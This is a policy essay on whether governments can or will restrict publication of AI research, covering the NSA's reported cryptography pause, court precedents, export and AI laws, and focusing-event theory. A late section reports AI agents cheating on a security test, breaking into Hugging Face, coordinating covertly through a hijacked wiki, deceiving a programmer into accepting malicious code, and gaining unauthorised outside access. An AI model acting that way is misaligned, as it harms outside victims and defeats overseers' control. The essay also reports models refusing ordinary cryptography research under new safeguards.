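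Reuters went further the same day. According to its two anonymous sources, in a story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had done so since October, and Google's research had come to a near standstill in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would

- require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry,
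- give the agency a first look at significant findings,
- limit how far commercial AI users could search for weaknesses in encryption.

It had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies protect themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026), and its statement is compatible with a pause on one subject. Such a pause seems likely because several news organisations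 reported it, but their sources were anonymous and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention one. If there was a pause from October, Anthropic's November papers show that it did not stop all of the company's publishing on encryption.

Anthropic then changed its usage policy, which by 8 December barred customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems that its security relies on. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* also announced wider automatic safeguards. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, quotes the company as estimating that these would affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, and admitting that they might block legitimate work, including some number theory.

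This control is unusual because it restricts a research tool instead of a paper. It applies to a professor in Michigan and an engineer in Munich if both use Claude, and the company can enforce it by refusing requests, so it reaches further than a conference's rules. But either of them could switch to another company's model, download one with open weights, or work without AI.

### Objections to the restrictions

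Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would simply do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But general estimates of the lead may not apply to a subject as specialised as cryptography, and nobody outside these companies knows how close a rival is.

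Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears for academic research. Colleagues have told him that AI models now refuse ordinary work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Engineers need the same models to find vulnerable systems and design replacements, so a blunt restriction could slow this work as well as attacks. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers can't get. Reuters' sources say some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

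Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that open research is how people learn which encryption to trust. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it saw every new weakness first, it could warn the public sooner, but it could also keep some of them secret for its own use. Castro cites the 2013 revelations that the NSA had secretly influenced an official encryption standard to weaken it. The agency also reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in April. In May, criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the repair.

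Industry is divided. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports opposition to the restrictions from leading companies and independent experts. But Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast released on 6 December that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories, according to Grubbs. Companies that build the most advanced models may find such limits easier to accept than the people who depend on those models.

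### Why the companies held back

Very few organisations held the results. If three groups each have a 95% chance of withholding something and decide independently, the chance that it stays secret is 86%, compared with 36% for 20 groups. In 1981 the NSA needed the cooperation of a growing number of academics, while in 2026 it could talk to three companies. That advantage may be brief, because two of the three found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others with similar models could soon do the same.

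The companies could also report to an agency that understood the problem and cared about the answer. The NSA employs many of the world's best codebreakers, so it could judge a result without the companies having to publish it. A company worried about a new way to clone voices would struggle to find an equivalent agency. The NSA may also have had other leverage. VandeHei reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

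Hardly anyone disputed the hazard, either. Researchers argued for months about whether GPT-2 could do much harm, but breaking the encryption on bank payments would clearly be harmful. America's standards agency had already published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so the companies could warn people and tell them what to do without explaining the weakness. They also kept some of the credit, since people now know that they found something important.

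The warning still gave away part of the secret, because rivals now know that there are new weaknesses to find and that AI can find them. Flyorov made a similar inference when he noticed that journals had stopped publishing papers on fission and concluded that the Americans were working on it. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably judged that users would not hurry to replace their encryption without a reason.

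As of 8 December, these arrangements were not a field-wide norm. The NSA's proposed rules were not public, so most researchers could not know what they covered. Nobody had announced a penalty, and the agency has no authority over laboratories in China or universities in Europe. An academic in Zurich who found the same weakness could post it online the same day, with no way of knowing that the companies had agreed to withhold it.

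## Could a government simply impose publication limits on AI?

The NSA's reported proposals on cryptography would need the force of law to bind researchers who refused to cooperate. American courts would probably strike down a broad limit on publishing AI research but might accept a narrow one. Governments elsewhere have more legal freedom to limit publication but have mostly not restricted AI papers.

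### When American courts let the government stop a publication

A prior restraint prevents publication, either through an injunction against one article or through a rule that authors must get a licence first. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, partly because the public never sees the suppressed work and can't judge whether the government was right.

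The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. The U.S. Supreme Court refused. Its joint opinion held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it, which the government had not overcome.

The judges in the majority disagreed about what would justify an injunction against publication. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for one. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troop ship at sea. Potter Stewart and Byron White asked whether publication would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. White added that Congress had passed no law authorising these injunctions,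 and that newspapers might still face prosecution after they published.

The ruling still stands, and few AI papers would meet Brennan's test or Stewart's. A paper on cloning voices harms nobody until a criminal reads it, builds a tool and finds a victim. A working program that broke the encryption that banks use today would come closer to meeting them.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government won an injunction against *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the article's technical parts, though its author, Howard Morland, maintained that the information was already public. Warren thought the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case was that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing such data.

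Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work. He also reasoned that a court could later correct an order that wrongly silenced a magazine, but nobody could correct a nuclear war. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't account for how likely such a war is. If a conceivable path to catastrophe were enough to justify an order, the government could suppress a good deal of ordinary physics.

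No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right, because the government dropped the case after newspapers printed the secret information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. An appeals court lifted the injunction that September, more than six months after Warren's first order, and the article ran unchanged in November. The magazine's editors wrote in The Progressive that trying to suppress the article had brought out far more technical information than it contained. Warren's decision binds no other court, though judges have cited it since.

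### Whether code and weights count as speech

AI researchers publish code and model weights as well as papers. The closest precedent for limiting what they publish involves Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export the program, the academic paper and a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

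In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein. Cryptographers read source code to learn exactly how a method works, much as mathematicians read equations, so the panel treated it as expression. It found three main defects in the licensing rules, which by then also treated posting a program online as exporting it:

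- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
- An application that reached the president could wait there indefinitely.
- An author who lost could not appeal to a court.

The dissenting judge replied that most people use encryption code as a tool and have no interest in any ideas it conveys, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

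The victory lasted less than five months. That September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reported that the judge dismissed it after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. The judge did not decide whether those rules were constitutional.

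A parallel case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), set a firmer precedent. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said national security can outweigh that protection. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

Neither case involved model weights. The Bernstein panel relied on the fact that people read source code, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. A file of billions of weights seems more like object code, because nobody learns a method by reading it. The government could probably defend a limit on posting weights more easily than a limit on papers.

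The defects in the encryption rules also suggest that a lawful system of pre-publication review might need a narrow definition of hazard, a short deadline for reviewers and a quick appeal to a judge. The deadline and the appeal are easy to write into a statute, but the definition is harder. A ban on publishing methods that break named encryption standards might be narrow enough, but a ban on publishing "dangerous AI capabilities" would give officials about as much discretion as the rules the panel rejected.

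### The 1985 directive and the export rules

The government has more control over research it funds, because it can classify a project or attach conditions to a grant. Since 1985, however, its stated policy has favoured openness. The Reagan administration had worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem.

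The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) directed that the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, unlike a company's proprietary research. An agency that wants to keep such work secret has to classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

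Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a policy that scientists had fought hard for, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that a loophole left the administration a way to exert control. The directive does allow restrictions that a statute provides for. It also covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't protect an AI company's own work.

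Export rules protect a wider group. They generally don't apply to software that is publicly available or that results from fundamental research, although in the 1990s the government withheld those exemptions from encryption software. Research no longer counts as fundamental if it comes with limits on sharing the results, according to Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021). This could discourage restraint, because a university team that let a sponsor block its papers might then need a licence to show some results to a foreign colleague.

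### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the US government issued its first export control on AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Officials would normally approve exports to companies from a short list of allies and refuse the rest.

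Openly published weights were exempt because the export rules don't cover published technology. An American company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian firm but not to post them publicly. The threshold also rose with the best open model. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence. The rule might have prevented some thefts and private transfers, but it didn't restrict deliberate public release.

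Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and told officials not to enforce it. The formal repeal took longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which had earlier described its plan as rescinding parts of the rule, sent the White House a regulation in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

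### What the newer AI laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework. All must report serious incidents to the state and publish certain information about a new model when they release it, including when they post its weights. Companies may cut details from their safety documents to protect public safety or trade secrets. The law doesn't forbid releasing a model or limit what anyone may put in a research paper.

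New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a company from posting a model's weights, but later amendments removed it. The Illinois law of July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither law restricts the publication of research papers.

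The European Union's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as well as most research on a model before it reaches the market. But offering weights for download can count as putting a model on the market, so developers of open models above the Act's computing threshold still have duties under it. The European Commission can also require developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. Of all these laws, the Act comes closest to a binding control on release, but withdrawing a model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers who feared that the Act would restrict open-source publication were partly right about the largest models, but not about papers.

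The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Reuters reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. The terms cover how companies manage their own risks and don't require anyone to withhold a paper.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, they would apply to deploying restricted models overseas but not to foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It may still affect the first release of a new method, which isn't yet public. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that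 exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

### The case against government control

Opponents of publication limits worry first about the officials who would enforce them. Reviewers would tend to block too much, because they may be blamed if a paper they clear leads to an attack but will seldom hear about a cure or repair that was lost because they blocked a useful one. They may also block papers to protect the government from embarrassment. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Douglas wrote that the First Amendment's dominant purpose was to stop officials from suppressing embarrassing information. A paper showing that an army's AI targeting system often makes mistakes could help an enemy, but voters would also want to read it.

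Vague rules lead people to censor themselves. The Ninth Circuit panel cited evidence that some people in cryptography were already doing so because they feared how officials would treat their future licence applications. A professor with tenure and a free lawyer might fight the rules for eight years, as Bernstein did, but a doctoral student would probably choose another topic.

Restrictions also damage science, because researchers find errors by reading and testing one another's work. The panel noted that the government was deliberately slowing a flourishing science, and that people need encryption to protect their privacy. Much of the cryptography that worried American officials from the 1970s onwards now protects ordinary payments and messages. In AI, a censor might well start with papers on removing a model's safeguards or on models that deceive their testers, and safety researchers need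 those papers to fix these problems.

The public needs evidence too. *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that open debate protected the country better than secrecy. Warren answered that people can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb. His answer is a good one for bombs, whose danger nobody doubted, but it is less convincing for AI because experts still disagree about how dangerous the systems are and much of the evidence is technical.

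Together, these objections make a very strong case against licensing AI papers in general, but a weaker one against a narrow limit on publishing model weights. A company can describe a dangerous model and let outside scientists test it without publishing the weights, and it can publish them later if the fear proves mistaken.

### Are governments unable or unwilling?

The hydrogen bomb case supports the view that AI has no binding rule because there is no law to base one on. Warren stopped Morland's article largely because Congress had passed a statute, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The case does not explain why Congress hasn't passed one.

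The American constitution can't explain why other governments have held back. An English court blocked the paper on car keys, and the Dutch government required a licence for a bird flu manuscript. The European Convention on Human Rights permits limits on expression that are necessary for national security or to prevent crime, but European legislators exempted research. Chinese authors have much weaker protection against censorship than American ones, yet China's draft also exempts published papers.

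Governments evidently think openness benefits them. Even during the Cold War, the White House justified its 1985 policy partly by arguing that American security depended on strong science, which needed a free exchange of ideas. China's AI companies win foreign customers by releasing their weights. In 2025 the Commerce Department could perhaps have removed the exemption for open weights, as officials had done for encryption software. Doing so would have risked another case like Bernstein's, and fear of the courts may have contributed to its decision to keep the exemption. But the Trump administration then abandoned even the limits on closed weights, which raised much less of a free-speech problem, citing innovation and diplomacy.

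That preference can change quickly when officials see a specific threat. Nineteen months after the department dropped the rule on weights, the NSA, under the same administration, was reportedly considering limits on cryptography research. Castro thinks these limits could be the most significant in America since the 1990s.

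## Do binding controls need a shock first?

Many people expect governments to impose binding rules on AI only after a disaster. If they are right, AI may lack a binding publication norm mainly because nothing has gone wrong badly enough to prompt one.

### What counts as a focusing event

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a danger on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes policymaking as three "streams". In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections and public opinion determine whether officials want to act. New policies become likely when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

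For a disaster to lead to binding controls, someone must already have a workable proposal, because attention usually fades before specialists can write one. Some institution also needs the power and the motive to adopt it.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to include powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. Under Birkland's stricter definition, as set out in Mowl's *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (2005), the event must be sudden and rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at the same time, which gives officials little chance to play it down. A plane crash qualifies, but road deaths spread over a year don't, even if they are far more numerous.

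In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate. Interest groups then fought to widen the debate or contain it. But an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later acknowledged that these early models included the features of the event but not the policy and politics around it.

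### Five fields compared

| Field | Triggering event | Did anyone come to harm first? | Time until a rule | Who could enforce it | What the rule bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Discovery of fission, January 1939, followed by war | Not before the voluntary scheme; atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people before the law | Over a year to voluntary review; seven and a half years to a law | The US government, through the courts | Disclosure of nuclear data by anyone under American law |
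| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' warning letter, July 1974 | No | 23 months | NIH, through its grants | Experiments at institutions that took NIH money |
| H5N1 bird flu | Announcement of an airborne strain, September 2011 | No | 6 months | Federal funding agencies | Funded experiments on listed pathogens |
| Cryptography | Academics' new encryption methods, November 1976 | No | Just over 4 years to a voluntary scheme | Nobody | Nothing, since authors could ignore it |
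| Clinical trials | Lawsuit over hidden antidepressant trials, June 2004 | Probably | 3 months to an announcement, 13 to the start date | Leading medical journals | Registration of trials that researchers wanted to publish there |

In the lawsuit in the last row, New York State accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing trials of an antidepressant in children. Some of those trials had linked the drug to suicidal thoughts.

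Harm came before a binding rule in only two of the five fields, nuclear physics and clinical trials. The enforcement column is a better guide to which rules became binding. Recombinant DNA and cryptography both alarmed people in the 1970s without hurting anyone, but only the biologists got a binding rule. NIH could withhold their grants, while the NSA had no comparable power over academic cryptographers.

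Five cases can't prove much, especially since the choice of triggering event is a matter of judgement. For instance, the H5N1 response took six months counted from the trigger chosen here, but biologists had already been discussing the problem for a decade.

### The mousepox paper and the slow route to a rule

In February 2001 an Australian team led by Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw published a paper on mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice. They added a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a molecule that helps regulate the immune system, to the virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and about half of a group of vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way.

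For years the mousepox paper led only to advice. In 2003 a group of journal editors said they might occasionally decline to publish a paper because it could cause harm. Later that year a committee of the US National Academies recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The government created the NSABB in 2004, and the board proposed an oversight framework in 2007. Agencies did not have to follow a government-wide policy until March 2012, after the bird flu dispute and 11 years after the paper.

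This history fits Kingdon's theory well. The mousepox paper prompted specialists to write a proposal, and the bird flu papers gave officials a reason to adopt it. But the policy would not have required review of the Australian mousepox experiment, even if an American agency had funded it, because mousepox was not among the 15 listed agents.

Deaths brought faster action, though not on publication. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. By June 2002 Congress had passed a law requiring laboratories to register if they possessed certain dangerous pathogens, whereas earlier rules had covered only transfers between laboratories. The letters showed that someone could obtain anthrax, so Congress restricted access to it.

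### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, which exposed the girls to unknown risks for little medical benefit. Chinese guidelines had barred pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but provided no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

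China then changed its laws. Its new civil code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In December 2020, 25 months after the announcement, an amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years in the worst cases.

The scandal evidently sped up Chinese legislation. But Britain had outlawed the same kind of pregnancy years earlier, without a scandal, in a general law on embryo research, so even this rule doesn't need a shock. Both countries restricted the procedure but left scientists free to publish papers on gene editing.

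### Shocks that led to no rule

Anyone who studies only fields with binding rules will exaggerate the importance of shocks. Suppose 40 fields had a shock and 6 of them later got binding rules, while 10 fields had no shock and 1 of them got rules. A historian who looked only at the seven fields with rules would see that six of them (86%) had a shock, and might conclude that rules practically require one. Yet the chance of getting rules was only 15% with a shock, compared with 10% without one.

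Shocks do not always lead to limits on publication. After the 2017 cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals, neither Britain nor the United States forbade researchers to publish software flaws. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats Covid-19 as a prime example of a focusing event, accompanied by misinformation and political polarization. The pandemic killed millions of people and started a bitter argument over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, but American biologists and journals still mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

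### What followed AI's shocks

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed millions of people what AI could do. It fits Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event better than Birkland's, because it didn't cause concentrated harm. Governments responded fairly quickly. In July 2023 China issued rules for public-facing generative AI services, which exempted organisations that developed the technology without offering it to the public. The same month, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October. European legislators had been working on the AI Act since 2021, so they already had a bill and could expand its requirements for general-purpose models.

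All of these measures dealt mainly with models and services. ChatGPT probably affected publication more through the market, by giving companies a commercial reason to stop sharing their methods.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned that its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company would not release it publicly. Selected companies could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards.

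Eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

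Mythos was probably not the only cause of the order. CPO Magazine quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck, who thinks the model accelerated a return to testing before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI already had voluntary testing agreements with the government.

The order also rules out its use to create a mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Officials have apparently gone further in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to require approval before the release of an advanced model as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. In both the order and this reported practice, the government has addressed the release of models, not the publication of papers.

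**AI agents escaped from their test environments** in several incidents that became public from July 2026 onwards. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that METR investigators found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented human identities and tried to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Lieu) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

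The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting Birkland's definition. It was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow. The incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages fits less well, because the company seems to have known about it many months before the public did, according to Moody.

Proposals were ready too. On 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to require companies to report AI incidents. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, supported compulsory reporting and called for the government to oversee models that companies use only internally.

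Congress took up the issue but did not agree on a law that autumn. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. By 29 September, bipartisan talks on another bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI safety board with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted any federal law to deal with conflicting state laws as well. Hours later the White House released the voluntary accord with AI companies, according to Roll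 Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. A licence to release a model would presumably cover posting its weights, so one of these bills could restrict that form of publication. None of the responses to the escapes targeted research papers, which makes sense because no published paper had caused the escapes. If anything, the escapes led people to demand that companies disclose more.

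### What a disaster might produce

Optimists think a disaster would overcome the resistance that defeated Warner's bill. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored it, said that if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. The bird flu policy shows how fast officials can act when they already have a proposal. Legislators could start from several existing proposals for reviewing hazardous AI research.

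Others, including Cruz, fear a rushed law. He warned in September that Congress "must not legislate on the issue of artificial intelligence hastily". Legislators under pressure might pass a vague ban that also covers safety research, much as the American funding pause of 2025 covered work on tuberculosis. This is a weaker argument for waiting, however, because Congress is more likely to rush if it puts off legislating until after a disaster.

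A disaster might also change very little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build very powerful AI and argues that a limited disaster would not slow it by itself. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it, so learning that it would be worse than expected would make winning and losing less attractive by the same amount.

A disaster could even speed up the race if each company thinks its own AI is the safest. Suppose a company gives its own system a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 10% chance. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, letting the rival win adds 5 units of expected harm. If a smaller disaster convinces the company that a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, letting the rival win adds 10, so the company has more reason to hurry. In the model, a disaster helps only if it leads to something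 that changes the companies' incentives, such as legal liability. The model concerns building AI, but a company could reason the same way about publishing a defence before a rival publishes an attack.

A disaster would probably produce a rule about publication only if people also traced it to something researchers had published. This would be fairly easy if criminals had used a model with open weights and investigators found a copy. It would be much harder if the criminals had combined ideas from a dozen papers, or used an AI agent that had learned from those papers. Legislators would therefore be more likely to restrict weights than papers.

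The kind of disaster would also matter. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, officials could adapt the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which already set out what to control and how strictly. No comparable scheme exists for speech research, so if fraudsters used cloned voices to empty millions of bank accounts, officials would probably regulate banks and telephone companies rather than the research.
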